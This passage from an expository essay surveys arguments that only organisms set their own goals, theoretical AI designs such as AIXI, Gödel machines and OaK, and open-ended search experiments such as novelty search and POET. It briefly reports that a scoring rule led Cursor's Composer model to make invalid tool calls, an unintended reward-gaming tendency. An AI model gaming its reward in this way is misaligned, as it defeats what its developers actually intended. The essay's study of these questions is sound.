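In the 3SUM case, even the problem was not chosen entirely by a person. The employee asked for better codes, and Claude attacked the assumption that made them secure. People had stated that assumption long before, and attacking it is a natural way to check whether a code is safe, but nobody had asked for an algorithm that would refute it.

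## Arguments that only living things set their own goals

When Claude attacked the assumption behind the codes it was supposed to improve, nobody had asked for that approach, but an employee had still set the task. Some biologists think this will always be so. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) accepts that an algorithm can have a purpose and can even select among several objectives without human help. But he thinks it always acts on behalf of a person or organisation, whereas even a bacterium acts on its own behalf. He bases this on three differences between organisms and algorithms.

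### Cells and programs

The first difference is that organisms continuously produce and assemble their own physical parts, which biologists call *autopoiesis*. A cell's metabolism, for example, makes chains of amino acids, which fold into working proteins only if the acidity and salt levels inside the cell are right. Some of these proteins sit in the cell's membrane and keep those levels right, and others, the enzymes, drive the metabolism that makes the chains. Each process depends on the others, and the cell has to keep them going or it falls apart. According to Jaeger, this gives the cell a goal that nobody assigned to it, which is to stay alive. A program doesn't have to do anything to persist. Someone can delete it and reload a stored copy, and it will run as well as before.

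Organisms also don't separate software from hardware, as computer designers do to let one machine run any program. A cell's DNA is somewhat like software because it specifies proteins, but those proteins include the machinery that reads the DNA, as if a program built the computer that runs it. Even a robot's program relies on sensors and motors that somebody else provided, whereas an organism grows its own.

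The third difference is the kind of world each faces. In a *small world*, every problem has a defined starting point, target and set of possible steps between them. Chess is a small world, despite its vast number of positions. In a *large world*, most problems are not defined in advance, and information is scarce, ambiguous or misleading. An organism must first work out what is relevant. Jaeger argues that no algorithm can do this in general, because choosing the relevant features is itself a search problem, which needs its own set of relevant features, and so on without end.

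### Screwdrivers and engine blocks

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, develop the idea of a large world using *affordances*, the opportunities and obstacles that surroundings present to a creature with particular goals and abilities. People use screwdrivers to tighten screws, open paint cans, wedge doors and scrape putty off windows. Nobody can list all these uses, because new goals and situations keep creating more.

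No one can deduce one use of an object from another, either. An engine block works as a paperweight because it is heavy, and it can crack a coconut because it has hard, sharp corners. A planning program could work out the second use if its programmer supplied the facts that the block has such corners, that breakable things break when hit against them, and that coconuts are breakable. But Roli and colleagues say the program would not have discovered anything new, because those facts already implied the use.

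They think a robot would do no better. Moving at random, it might bump into the engine block and register that the block is hard, but it couldn't know that hardness matters for opening coconuts and the block's position doesn't. If the solution required several such discoveries, the robot would get no sign of progress until the last one. They apply the same reasoning to evolution, which can exploit properties that no fixed list of variables includes, and conclude that artificial-life simulations can't produce real novelty.

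López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, make the idea of a fixed list more precise. They describe an organisation at time t by a model with three parts, (V, G, K). V is the set of variables, G is a diagram of which variables influence which, and K contains the probabilities that govern those influences. The model can change in three ways, which the gardener with the seedling can illustrate:

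- Only K changes. The gardener refits the line to new measurements.
- G and K change. The gardener has always recorded watering too, and now starts using it to predict height.
- V changes as well. The gardener buys a thermometer, and temperature enters the records for the first time.

Ordinary training changes only K in a neural network. López-Díaz and Gershenson argue that living things can also change V, by acquiring new senses and new ways of acting. They say standard mathematics covers changes to K and G, but acknowledge that they don't yet have a complete mathematics for changes to V.

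### The premises

Put together, the biological argument has four premises:

1. A system has goals of its own only if it makes and maintains itself.
2. A program can't make and maintain itself, because it is separate from the hardware that runs it.
3. Nobody can list in advance all the uses that an organism may find for the things around it.
4. A program can find only what its original variables and rules already contain.

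The first two imply that every program's goals come from outside it, and the last two imply that organisms can find opportunities that no program can. Roli and colleagues conclude that artificial general intelligence is impossible for any system equivalent to an ordinary computer.

### Do goals require self-manufacture?

Staying alive is a clear example of a goal that comes from self-maintenance, but many human goals are much less closely tied to it. A mathematician may work for years on a problem that has no bearing on survival. Jaeger explains most self-sacrifice by its benefits to relatives, and regards suicide as an exception that takes considerable effort. This account may explain why evolved creatures rarely act against their own survival, but it doesn't show that a goal unrelated to survival requires a body that makes itself.

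Self-manufacture isn't sufficient for setting goals either. Roli and colleagues say that a system that only maintains and repairs itself can't yet adjust its goals to its circumstances. It is harder to tell whether self-manufacture is necessary. Every creature known to set its own goals makes itself, but each is also a product of evolution and made of carbon compounds, so the examples can't show which of these features matters. If "goals of its own" means goals that arise from self-manufacture, the premise is true by definition, but we can infer little from it about what a program might do.

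Human goals also seem to have been set from outside, by natural selection. People feel hunger and fear because ancestors who felt them left more descendants, and Jaeger himself says that evolution gave bacteria the ability to tell nutrients from toxins. One reply is that natural selection has no purposes, so it can't assign a goal as a programmer can. A bacterium's goal is also its own in the sense that the bacterium dies if it doesn't achieve it.

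That is a real difference in who has something at stake, but not in where the goal came from. If an outside origin disqualifies a goal, a bacterium's attraction to sugar isn't its own; otherwise, a program could have goals of its own despite acquiring them in training. The argument then has to rest on the claim that a program has nothing at stake.

### Machines that build themselves

Suppose a computer controlled a factory that made its hardware. Jaeger argues in *The Cyborg Myth* that something would still have to make the factory's machines, and something else would have to make the machines that made those, until eventually people supplied the first ones. But he also says that the origin of life poses "the mother of a starting problem", because all of a cell's processes need one another. Once a cell exists, its parts jointly produce one another, so there is no regress. A factory whose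 machines could together build every machine in it would avoid the regress in the same way.

Nobody has built such a factory, and there are good engineering reasons to expect that it will take a long time. Jaeger points out that present materials are too inflexible, and that we don't know how to design a general-purpose computer without separating hardware from software. He could also say that a machine whose code rebuilt its hardware would no longer be a computer in the usual sense. This would preserve the premise about programs but not settle what other machines people could build. Jaeger accepts that life and minds might exist in very different chemistries, though he thinks metal and silicon are probably too rigid.

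López-Díaz and Gershenson go further and say that what a system is made of doesn't matter, provided it has the right organisation. They propose several measurements, including a *semantic closure index*. It covers a system's "interpreters", the parts that turn signals into effects, and gives each a weight for its importance to keeping the system going:

index = weight of the working interpreters that the system itself maintains / weight of all its interpreters

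Suppose a robot depends on three equally important interpreters, all made in a factory. Its index is 0, but would rise to 1/3 if the robot learned to rebuild one of them by itself. On this index, self-maintenance is a matter of degree, so a robot could have some of it. The researchers call the measurements preliminary and leave experimental tests to future work.

A self-maintaining system that exists only in a simulation is a harder case. Jaeger agrees that programs can imitate self-production, including programs whose operations rewrite their own rules. But he thinks any simulation of an organism must be incomplete, partly because of an argument by the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen. In Rosen's diagram of a cell, a process f turns nutrients into products, a process Φ uses those products to replace f, and a process β uses f to replace Φ. The loop closes if the system also produces β.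 Rosen argued that no single model can capture everything such a system may do. Roli and colleagues compare this to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, but stress that programs may still be able to simulate many or even most of an organism's behaviours.

Specialists disagree about the proof. *An applied mathematician's perspective on Rosennean Complexity* (2017) argues that the closed loop doesn't follow from Rosen's construction, and treats it as a hypothesis to test on real organisms. *Integral Biomathics* describes a published rebuttal that judged the central proof wrong. They disagree partly because Rosen's ideas changed over time, and *Closing the Loop* (2024) points out that his best-known book never uses the word "computable". *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) still maintains that no computational description can fully capture the loop. Because the proof is disputed, it is weak support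 for a claim of impossibility, and even a valid proof would show only that a simulation can't reproduce all of an organism's behaviour, not that the simulated system has no goals.

### Unlistable and uncomputable

Roli and colleagues infer that because nobody can list all the uses of a screwdriver, an algorithm can't deal with them. The premise is plausible, but the inference is much less so, because a program doesn't need a list of its results to produce them. For example, a simple program can take a whole number, halve it if it is even, triple it and add 1 if it is odd, and repeat until it reaches 1. Starting from 26 takes 10 steps and starting from 28 takes 18, but starting from 27 takes 111 and goes as high as 9,232. Even someone who knows the rule perfectly can be surprised by what it does, and mathematicians have proved that no general method can predict the behaviour of every program.

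Roli and colleagues anticipated this objection and reply that a program's unpredictability reflects only the observer's limits, because its results still follow from its rules. This is correct, but it weakens their own case. Our inability to predict what use a crow will find for a twig may also reflect our limits, so it doesn't show that the crow's brain isn't computing.

Their stronger reply is that a program can only recombine fixed elements, like Lego bricks, while a person can bring sticky tape and a cutter and make pieces that nobody had specified. But how much this restricts a program depends on how small the elements are. A simulation can't contain half a brick if its smallest unit is a whole one, but it can if it tracks tiny pieces of plastic and the forces between them, even if its programmer never thought of cutting a brick. Similarly, a language model's tokens are fixed before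 training, but the model can use them to define a word that nobody has used before.

If the half-brick wasn't new because it was implicit in the simulation from the start, then the person who discovered that an engine block could be used on coconuts found nothing new either, since that use was implicit in the physics of metal and shells. The contrast holds only if organisms produce novelty that isn't implicit in physics. Jaeger believes something like this. He holds that organisms break no physical laws, but that those laws don't fully determine how an organism builds and changes itself. The screwdriver example is not enough to support this much larger claim.

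Three years after Jaeger described algorithms as tools that need no thought, an AI system found the core of the 3SUM refutation in a session without human input. This also weakens an example from Roli and colleagues, who said that insight like that of the mathematician Andrew Wiles is not algorithmic. Wiles compared his work on Fermat's last theorem to stumbling through dark rooms until he found each light switch. Either an algorithm had such insight in the 3SUM case, or important mathematical discoveries can happen without it.

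The engine block is also a poor test now because people have already written about many of the odd uses a chatbot can easily suggest for it, including cracking coconuts. A better test would use an unfamiliar object and let the system experiment with it.

Roli and colleagues also say that an AI program's outputs depend entirely on its inputs, and that none of its actions come from the history of its internal organisation. A forum post, *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world*, objects that this history is just memory, which a language model has in its weights and its context. The objection is right about behaviour, since two models with different training can respond differently to the same question. López-Díaz and Gershenson would reply that memory can come from outside, and that an agent must also maintain the machinery that gives its memory meaning. That reply makes the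 argument depend on self-manufacture again, and memory adds nothing to it.

### Current systems and all possible algorithms

The claim that current AI systems lack goals of their own is much easier to defend than the claim that every algorithm must lack them. A language model doesn't make or repair its hardware, secure its power supply or choose its training objective. López-Díaz and Gershenson therefore say that a language model on its own fails their test, though it could become part of a larger system that passes.

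Even so, the people who set an objective don't necessarily choose what the system does. Cursor's engineers wrote the scoring rule that led Composer to make invalid tool calls, but they didn't intend that behaviour. Whether such a tendency counts as the system's own goal depends on whether "own" requires a stake in survival or only that nobody chose the goal.

The claim about all algorithms rests on two unproven premises, that only a system that makes itself can have goals and that no program can be part of such a system in the relevant sense. *Cognition spaces* (2026) compares natural, artificial and hybrid cognition without drawing a sharp line between them. It attributes the gaps to evolutionary accident, physical constraints and the limits of current designs, which may change.

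Some defenders of the biological argument have also suggested ways around it. Roli and colleagues mention robots built from living cells. López-Díaz and Gershenson use the name *neomachines* for constructed systems that would partly produce and revise their own means of sensing and acting, and say these might eventually be artificial. They propose ways to recognise such a machine but give no plan for building one.

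## Designs on paper for AI without fixed parameters or a fixed objective

A clear design on paper is enough to show that someone has conceived of AI that works differently, and people have sought such designs for almost as long as computers have existed. On 20 February 1947 Alan Turing lectured to the London Mathematical Society about the Automatic Computing Engine, a computer he had designed. According to the University of Auckland's *Alan Turing*, this was the first public lecture to mention computer intelligence.

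In his *Lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine*, Turing imagined a machine that could modify its own instructions if good reason arose. After some time the instructions might have "altered out of all recognition", while the machine still did worthwhile calculations. Turing compared it to a pupil who had learned much from a teacher but had gone much further through independent effort, and thought that people would then have to regard the machine as intelligent.

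So the idea of AI with a changeable program is older than any AI program. But Turing knew his remark wasn't a design. He said that letting a machine alter its own instructions provides a mechanism for learning from experience, but "does not get us very far". A program that overwrites itself at random will almost certainly break, so it needs a rule for choosing its changes. Later designs differ mainly in that rule.

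### Every computable hypothesis at once

In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff published a method of prediction that uses every computer program that could have produced the data so far, rather than a single form of model. A program q that is ℓ(q) bits long gets the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), so each extra bit halves the weight. The probability of each possible continuation is proportional to the total weight of the programs that predict it. As new data arrive, the method drops any program they contradict.

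In a simplified example, the list contains only two programs, and both reproduce the seedling's heights of 2, 3 and 5 centimetres in its first three weeks. Program A adds 1, then 2, then 3, and so on, giving the parabola from the first section. Program B adds 1, then 2, then 4, doubling each time. If A is 20 bits long and B is 22, A has four times the weight of B. The method therefore gives a probability of 0.8 to A's prediction of 8 centimetres for week 4 and 0.2 to B's prediction of 9. The plant then measures 9, which rules out A, and B predicts 17 for week 5. The method has moved from a parabola to an exponential curve without anyone choosing a new model form. The full list also contains every other program, including one that prints the prime numbers and so predicts 7 for week 4.

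Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, extended the method to an agent called AIXI, which acts and receives rewards. Each program q now stands for a possible environment, which takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. At every step AIXI follows the plan p with the highest value of

Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · V(p, q)

The sum runs over all environments that fit everything the agent has done and observed. V(p, q) is the total reward that plan p would collect from environment q before a chosen time limit, called the *horizon*.

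Suppose that two environments remain, again with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The left lever gives a reward of 1 in both. The right lever gives nothing in the likelier environment and 3 in the other. With one pull left, AIXI chooses the left lever, because 1 is more than the right lever's expected reward of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. With ten pulls left, AIXI tries the right lever once and then stays with whichever is better, because this gives 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 9 = 13.2 on average, compared with 10 for always pulling the left lever. AIXI therefore explores when doing so raises its expected total reward, without a separate rule for curiosity.

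AIXI has no weights to train, and Hutter calls the theory "parameter-free", but it still depends on some of its designer's choices, including the horizon and the programming language. In a language with a built-in instruction for doubling, program B might take only 18 bits, and the odds would be 4 to 1 in favour of 9 centimetres. Hutter considers this dependence slight because enough data will outweigh any such advantage, but it can matter when data are scarce.

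AIXI's reward also comes from outside the agent. Hutter explains that people will eventually be the agent's environment, and "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". The objection to a fixed model form therefore doesn't apply to AIXI, but the one to a fixed goal still does.

No computer can run AIXI, because no general method can tell whether a program will eventually produce an output or run forever. Hutter describes a bounded version that considers only programs up to length l and allows each t steps, so its computing time grows as t · 2^l. There are about 10^30 programs of 100 bits, which is the length of about a dozen characters of text. A computer that tried a billion billion of them every second would take 40,000 years to try them all.

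Even with unlimited computing power, AIXI is optimal only on average across environments, with simpler ones given more weight, so another agent may do better in a particular environment. In one of Hutter's examples, the first action determines whether the agent gets a reward at every later step or never gets one, and the two possible environments reverse which action has which result. Any agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can make the wrong choice and never recover.

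Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), a group at Google DeepMind that includes Hutter, argue in *From AGI to ASI* that training a huge network to predict text can be seen as approximating Solomonoff's method with limited resources. On this view, a fitted network with frozen weights is a feasible approximation of the parameter-free ideal rather than a rival to it, which complicates any attempt by critics of data-fitting to claim AIXI as their alternative. Genewein and colleagues call their arguments for taking current methods this far neither complete nor conclusive, and they list continual learning among the clear weaknesses of today's models.

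### A program that proves its own improvements

AIXI's formula stays fixed even as its beliefs change. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) designed a machine that can rewrite all of its software, but only after it proves that the change will help.

The starting software has two parts. A problem solver deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning program. A *proof searcher* looks for improvements. The software also contains axioms that describe the hardware, the environment as far as anyone knows it, the starting software itself and the goal. The goal takes the form of a utility function u, typically the total reward that the machine can expect during the rest of its life. A rewrite happens in three steps:

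1. The proof searcher runs many small programs, each of which writes a piece of new code and a proof about it. These programs can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, a recorded fact about the machine's state, or a valid deduction from earlier lines, so no false step can get in.
2. A checking routine tests whether the last line of the proof says that u is higher if the machine switches to the new code at a certain time than if it keeps its present code.
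3. If so, and if that time hasn't passed, the machine runs the new code. The new code may overwrite anything in the old software, including the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber proved that any switch made in this way is *globally optimal*, even though the machine takes the first improvement it can prove. This is because "keeping the present code" includes everything that code might do later, such as finding a better rewrite. Suppose some new code would double the machine's speed but delete its proof searcher. If the present code would soon find a way to quadruple the speed, waiting is worth more, so the statement needed for the switch is false and a machine with consistent axioms can't prove it.

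In the theorem, switching now is "optimal" only compared with what this particular machine would otherwise have gone on to do, so a much better program may exist that its searcher would never find. The guarantee also depends on the axioms. If they describe the environment wrongly, the machine can prove that a harmful change is useful.

The machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A Gödel machine therefore can't make some useful changes, because it can't prove that they are useful. Schmidhuber replies that if no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either". This is the weakest part of his case, because engineers constantly improve software without being able to prove that a change will help. They try the change and measure the result. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a later experimental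 system, uses such tests instead of proofs.

The utility function is part of the software, so the machine can rewrite its goal as well. Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, quote Schmidhuber's condition: the new values must be "provably better according to the old ones". A machine built to win at chess could adopt the goal of composing music only after proving that doing so would make it win more chess. Nothing in the machine is permanently fixed, but each new goal must be justified by the previous one, and the first was written by people.

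Hegelich and colleagues, most of whom work for the company GaiaLogic, want to drop the requirement of proof. In their design, when a system can't settle a question, it builds a new framework of concepts. The new framework must preserve the inferences that the old one validated and settle at least one question that the old one could not. Several candidates may meet both conditions, and Hegelich and colleagues accept that the system may pick one that fails. They give no rule for what makes one framework better than another, which was also missing from Turing's remark.

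### Evolution without a target

Biological evolution produced wings, eyes and brains without aiming at any of them. Researchers in artificial life have long wanted programs that do something similar, and call a process *open-ended* if it goes on producing new and interesting things. In 2014 Lisa Soros and Kenneth Stanley proposed four conditions that an evolutionary process must meet to be open-ended. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, summarise them as follows:

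1. An individual must meet some minimum criterion before it can reproduce.
2. The evolution of new individuals creates new ways to meet the criterion, as the spread of plants made it possible to live by eating plants.
3. Individuals themselves decide how to interact with their world.
4. The way the system represents individuals doesn't limit how complex they can become.

The first condition replaces an objective with a minimum requirement. An animal has to survive and breed, but it doesn't have to be closer to some ideal than its parents were. The fourth excludes systems like the gardener's line, which can take any slope but can never become a curve. Soros and Stanley offered these as necessary conditions, so a program could meet all four and still stop producing anything interesting.

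Hughes and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, wanted a definition that would also cover systems that don't evolve. They imagine an observer watching a system produce a series of artifacts, which might be aircraft designs, scientific papers or strategies for a game. The observer has seen the first t artifacts and predicts a later one, number T. The expected error of the prediction is E[ℓ(t, T)]. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

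*Novelty:* for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

*Learnability:* for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

In words, there is always a later artifact that is harder to predict, and seeing more artifacts always makes a given one easier to predict. Suppose a student reads a laboratory's papers in order, and her error in predicting a paper equals how many papers it is past the last one she read. After 10 papers, her error is 2 for the 12th and 10 for the 20th, and there is always a paper further ahead that is harder to predict. Reading five more papers lowers her error for the 20th to 5.

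Two faulty televisions show why novelty and learnability are both necessary. One displays only random noise. A viewer can learn how often each shade appears, but after that no picture is harder to predict than any other, so the system isn't novel. On the other, somebody keeps switching to a channel with a different, arbitrarily chosen kind of noise. Each switch may surprise the viewer, but watching the earlier channels doesn't help them predict the next one, so the system isn't learnable.

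Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, as open-ended for expert players, because during training it kept producing strategies that surprised them and they could learn from. An observer who already knew perfect play would find nothing new in it, and an average player would eventually stop learning from it.

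The definition also includes some systems that nobody would call creative. Suppose a program prints 1, 2, 3 and so on forever, and an observer always expects the latest number to appear again. If the error is the difference between the predicted and actual numbers, this observer's errors follow the same pattern as the student's, so counting is open-ended for this observer. An observer who has noticed the rule makes no errors and finds no novelty.

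Hughes and colleagues suggest that reasonable observers, meaning those whose predictions come to approximate Solomonoff's method, would eventually agree about which systems are open-ended, and they might agree that very few are. Hutter gives a bound showing that such an observer's squared errors on any computable sequence add up to a finite total. A deterministic program with no outside input therefore can't keep surprising an ideal observer by any noticeable amount, though it may keep surprising people.

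An open-ended system can have a fixed objective. AlphaGo's was to win at Go. So even a far more general open-ended system, such as a successor to the simulated worlds of POET and AdA, wouldn't by itself answer critics who object to goals set by people.

### Unpredictable programs

The biologists in the previous section argued that algorithms can't produce real novelty because nobody can list it in advance. Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016), in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence*, reached a result that suggests the opposite. They considered deterministic systems that never run out of new states, each of which a program can compute. They call such a system *adapted* if a short program could work out its environment from its current state, for example by using an organism's genes to find the location of food.

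A program that lists the whole numbers would count as open-ended under a crude measure of complexity, because the numbers keep getting longer. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues therefore use measures that count only useful structure, so that a random string is as simple as a repetitive one. In *strong* open-ended evolution, complexity measured this way keeps growing and never falls by much.

They proved that a system can't be strongly open-ended if an algorithm can work out when each of its adapted states will occur. Such an algorithm, together with the number i, completely describes the time of the i-th adapted state. All the structure is in the algorithm, which never gets longer, and for infinitely many values of i the number itself is effectively random. The complexity therefore keeps returning to a low level. So a strongly open-ended system must be *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm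 can predict all its adaptations, even from a complete description of the system.

Open-ended programs must meet this condition, and some do. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues give a system that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin proposed as an example of strong open-endedness. An algorithm can therefore produce a series of adaptations that no algorithm could have predicted. But the result assumes infinitely many possible states, and a real computer has finite memory. If it runs deterministically and receives no input, it must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself. Undecidability also doesn't guarantee that a system will produce anything interesting.

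### Two research programmes

The computer scientist Jeff Clune has proposed *AI-generating algorithms*, which would learn how to build a general AI instead of leaving the design to people. Hughes and colleagues describe the proposal as combining three automatic searches, one for network designs, one for learning algorithms, and one for the data or tasks to learn from. In the gardener's case, the first search would select between lines and curves, the second would find a method of fitting them, and the third would select which plants to grow and measure.

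Clune's proposal specifies what to search over but not how to make the search feasible, or how to recognise tasks that lead towards general intelligence. Whoever runs the search chooses its goal. Hughes and colleagues point out that if the goal were to pass for human in conversation, the search could stop producing anything new once it succeeded. The search might also produce an ordinary fitted network, with only the design process automated.

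Richard Sutton presented another plan, OaK (short for "options and knowledge"), in 2025. An OaK agent learns by reinforcement and never stops adjusting its weights. It also learns a separate learning rate for each weight. It forms new concepts in a repeating cycle. Suppose a household robot constructs a new feature of its input that happens to indicate whether a door is open. The robot sets itself the subtask of making that feature active and learns a way of acting, called an *option*, that does so. It then learns a model of what the option leads to, for instance that it can enter the corridor after four seconds. It can then plan with "open the door" as a single step and build further features from this one.

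OaK therefore lets the parameters and part of the representation change, and the agent sets its own subtasks. But the overall reward still comes from outside, and the subtasks matter only as far as they help the agent obtain it. OaK also depended on continual learning in deep networks and the construction of good new features, and nobody had a reliable method for either when Sutton presented the plan. The second problem is close to Cao and Yang's vocabulary gap.

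### Deutsch's objection

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, thinks researchers are looking for the wrong kind of thing. In a 2012 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, he argued that artificial general intelligence must be possible, because a universal computer can in principle simulate any physical process, including those in a human brain. But he thinks nobody knows how to program it, because nobody has a theory of how people create new explanations.

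In *Possible Minds*, a 2019 collection of essays, Deutsch added that a general intelligence would be the opposite of today's AI. An engineer can specify what a chess program should achieve and test whether it does, but nobody can specify an explanation that no one has thought of yet, or write an objective that rewards a program for finding it. A mind that creates explanations must also be able to question any goal it is given. Deutsch concluded that making a program better at meeting a set objective leads away from general intelligence.

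This is a serious challenge to AIXI in particular, because AIXI starts with every computable hypothesis on its list and never has to invent one. Saying that a Sun-centred program was already on the list with a small weight does not explain how Copernicus came to put the Sun at the centre. The Gödel machine has a similar gap, since it tries programs until one produces a suitable proof.

But Deutsch's conclusion doesn't follow from the lack of a theory. Evolution produced creative brains without a theory of creativity, by keeping whatever reproduced. If a simple criterion can shape a creature that questions its own goals, then a fixed training objective doesn't prove that the resulting system can only pursue that objective. Deutsch could reply that evolution took billions of years and that we have no reason to expect a shortcut, but that would only show that the search might take a long time,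 not that meeting objectives is the opposite of creativity.

The mathematical results of 2026 also count against the stronger version of his argument, since fitted models found new proofs while working towards set targets. They don't refute the weaker version, because people had already stated the conjectures. The verifier gap remains for explanations of a kind that nobody has asked for, and none of the designs above includes a way to close it.

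### How much of the third claim survives

The first section divided the claim that nobody has conceived of a different kind of AI into three more specific challenges: to conceive of a general AI without fitted parameters, one that sets its own objective, and one that invents its own representation. The designs meet these challenges to different degrees.

| Design | Fitted parameters | Source of the goal | Source of new concepts |
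|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | None, though data change the weight of each hypothesis | A reward from outside | A complete list of computable hypotheses |
| Gödel machine | Optional | A utility function that can change only on its own terms | Rewritten code, after a proof |
| Evolution under Soros and Stanley's conditions | Not specified | A minimum criterion for reproducing | Not specified, but without a limit on complexity |
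| AI-generating algorithms | Probably, in the AI they produce | Whoever runs the search | An automatic search for designs and tasks |
| OaK | Yes, and they never stop changing | A reward from outside, plus subtasks | Features that the agent constructs |

AIXI is a design for a general AI without fitted parameters, so the claim that nobody has conceived of one has been false for more than twenty years. A critic can object that AIXI still learns everything from data, but that is a much broader complaint than one about fitted parameters, because it also applies to any creature that learns from experience.

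The claim is partly right about representation. AIXI and the Gödel machine can arrive at concepts their designers never thought of, but only by searching through an astronomical number of programs. OaK is a more plausible design for building up concepts gradually, but its most important step is still missing.

These designs do least to refute the claim about objectives. AIXI and the Gödel machine, the two fully specified designs, both evaluate everything against a goal that people wrote. Evolution under Soros and Stanley's conditions comes closest to working without such a goal, but those conditions are a test for a process and don't explain how to build a general intelligence. None of these designs would disprove a claim that nobody has yet described, in enough detail for someone else to program it, a general AI that chooses its own ultimate goals.

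## Experiments with search that has no fixed goal

Researchers have built many small systems that search without a fixed target, though nobody has built a general AI that chooses its own ultimate goals. These small systems usually replace the target with a weaker criterion, such as a reward for doing anything new or a minimum requirement for survival. Some found solutions that goal-directed search missed, though several of them later ran short of new things to find.

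### Rewarding whatever is different

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tested *novelty search* on simulated robots in a maze. A small neural network steers each robot, using six sensors that measure the distance to walls and four that indicate the direction of the exit. An evolutionary program keeps a population of networks and copies the best-scoring ones with random changes. It can also add units and connections, so the network's structure changes along with its parameters.

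In the goal-directed version, a robot scores better the closer it finishes to the exit. In novelty search, its score depends on how far it finishes from the places where other robots finished:

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

The sum runs over the k nearest finishing points, μ₁ to μₖ, from the current population and an archive of earlier robots. In the maze, dist is the squared distance. Suppose k is 2, the exit is at (3, 3), and three earlier robots finished at (1, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 1). A robot that finishes at (2, 2) has a novelty score of 1, and one that finishes at (6, 1) has a score of (16 + 25)/2 = 20.5. Goal-directed search selects the first robot because it is 1.4 from the exit, while the second is 3.6 away. But if a wall separates (2, 2) from the exit, that choice leads into a dead end, and the way round may go through (6, 1).

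Lehman and Stanley's harder maze had several such dead ends. Novelty search produced a robot that reached the exit in 39 of 40 runs, and goal-directed search did so in 3. Copying randomly chosen networks worked in 4, so distance to the exit was no better a guide than chance. Novelty search also did better with a simulated two-legged robot, which walked 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 after a search that rewarded distance. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) tested harder mazes, and in the most deceptive one goal-directed search found no solution in 100 runs.

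The maze's walls helped novelty search by limiting the number of different places where a robot could finish. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls, robots could get high novelty scores by wandering off in slightly different directions. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, against 2 for goal-directed search.

Novelty search still has an objective in the broad sense, since the program always tries to raise the same score, but the behaviours that earn a high score change as the archive fills. The researchers also chose how to describe a robot's behaviour, and this choice greatly affected the results. When they recorded only the robot's distance from the exit, instead of its finishing position, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs.

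### Generating problems along with solutions

A maze eventually has nothing left to teach. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, therefore let a program create new environments while it trained agents to cope with them. Each environment is an obstacle course for a simulated two-legged walker, and each has its own neural network to control the walker. POET begins with flat ground and an untrained network, then repeats three steps:

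1. It randomly alters courses whose walkers are doing well. It keeps a new course only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, and gives priority to courses unlike earlier ones.
2. It trains each network a little further on its own course.
3. It tries networks on one another's courses. If a visiting network does better than the resident one, a copy replaces the resident.

The third step, *transfer*, can help in unexpected ways. In one run, a walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle in a crouch. POET copied it to a new course with small stumps, where it kept stumbling until training taught it to walk upright. POET then copied the upright walker back to the flat course. After further training there, it scored 349, while the crouching walker scored 309 with the same amount of computation. When Wang and colleagues switched transfer off in three runs, POET solved none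 of the courses in the hardest category.

The researchers then trained new networks directly on courses that POET had created and solved. A walker counted as successful if it reached the end with a score of at least 230. On courses with wide gaps, rough ground and high stumps, the best scores from five attempts each were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6 respectively. Walkers lost 100 points for falling, so they had learned to stop in front of an obstacle. Training on a planned series of courses, from flat ground towards the target, often worked for the easiest category but failed on harder ones.

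This comparison somewhat favours POET, because the researchers selected courses that it had already solved. Nobody can give POET a particular course and expect it to produce a solution. The result does show that a training method can fail when it trains directly on a problem but succeed when it trains on other problems first. Dharna, Hoover and colleagues (2022) report in *Transfer Dynamics in Emergent Evolutionary Curricula* that earlier work with a version of POET for video games also found levels that direct training couldn't solve.

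Only the collection of courses lacks a fixed goal. Every walker keeps the same objective, mainly to move forward without falling. Wang and colleagues wrote that in a truly open-ended system even the reward function would eventually have to change. They also chose the kinds of obstacle and set a maximum for each, such as a stump height of 5.

*Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020), a second version, removed some of these limits. It used small networks that could grow to draw ever more detailed ground. A course now counts as new only if the walkers rank in a new order on it, regardless of how different it looks. For example, a walker that keeps one leg raised may come last on flat ground but first among high stumps.

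To see how long POET kept producing new courses, Wang and colleagues counted those that were neither too easy nor too hard for any walker so far and that POET eventually solved. For the original POET, the count levelled off after about 20,000 rounds. For the enhanced version, it rose almost steadily, with a slight slowdown after 30,000 rounds, until the runs ended at 60,000 rounds, after about 12 days on 750 processor cores. They expected this rise to stop eventually too, because a walker can cross only so many kinds of terrain. The terrain was also limited because the networks give only one ground height for each horizontal position, so no course can contain a tunnel or an overhanging rock.

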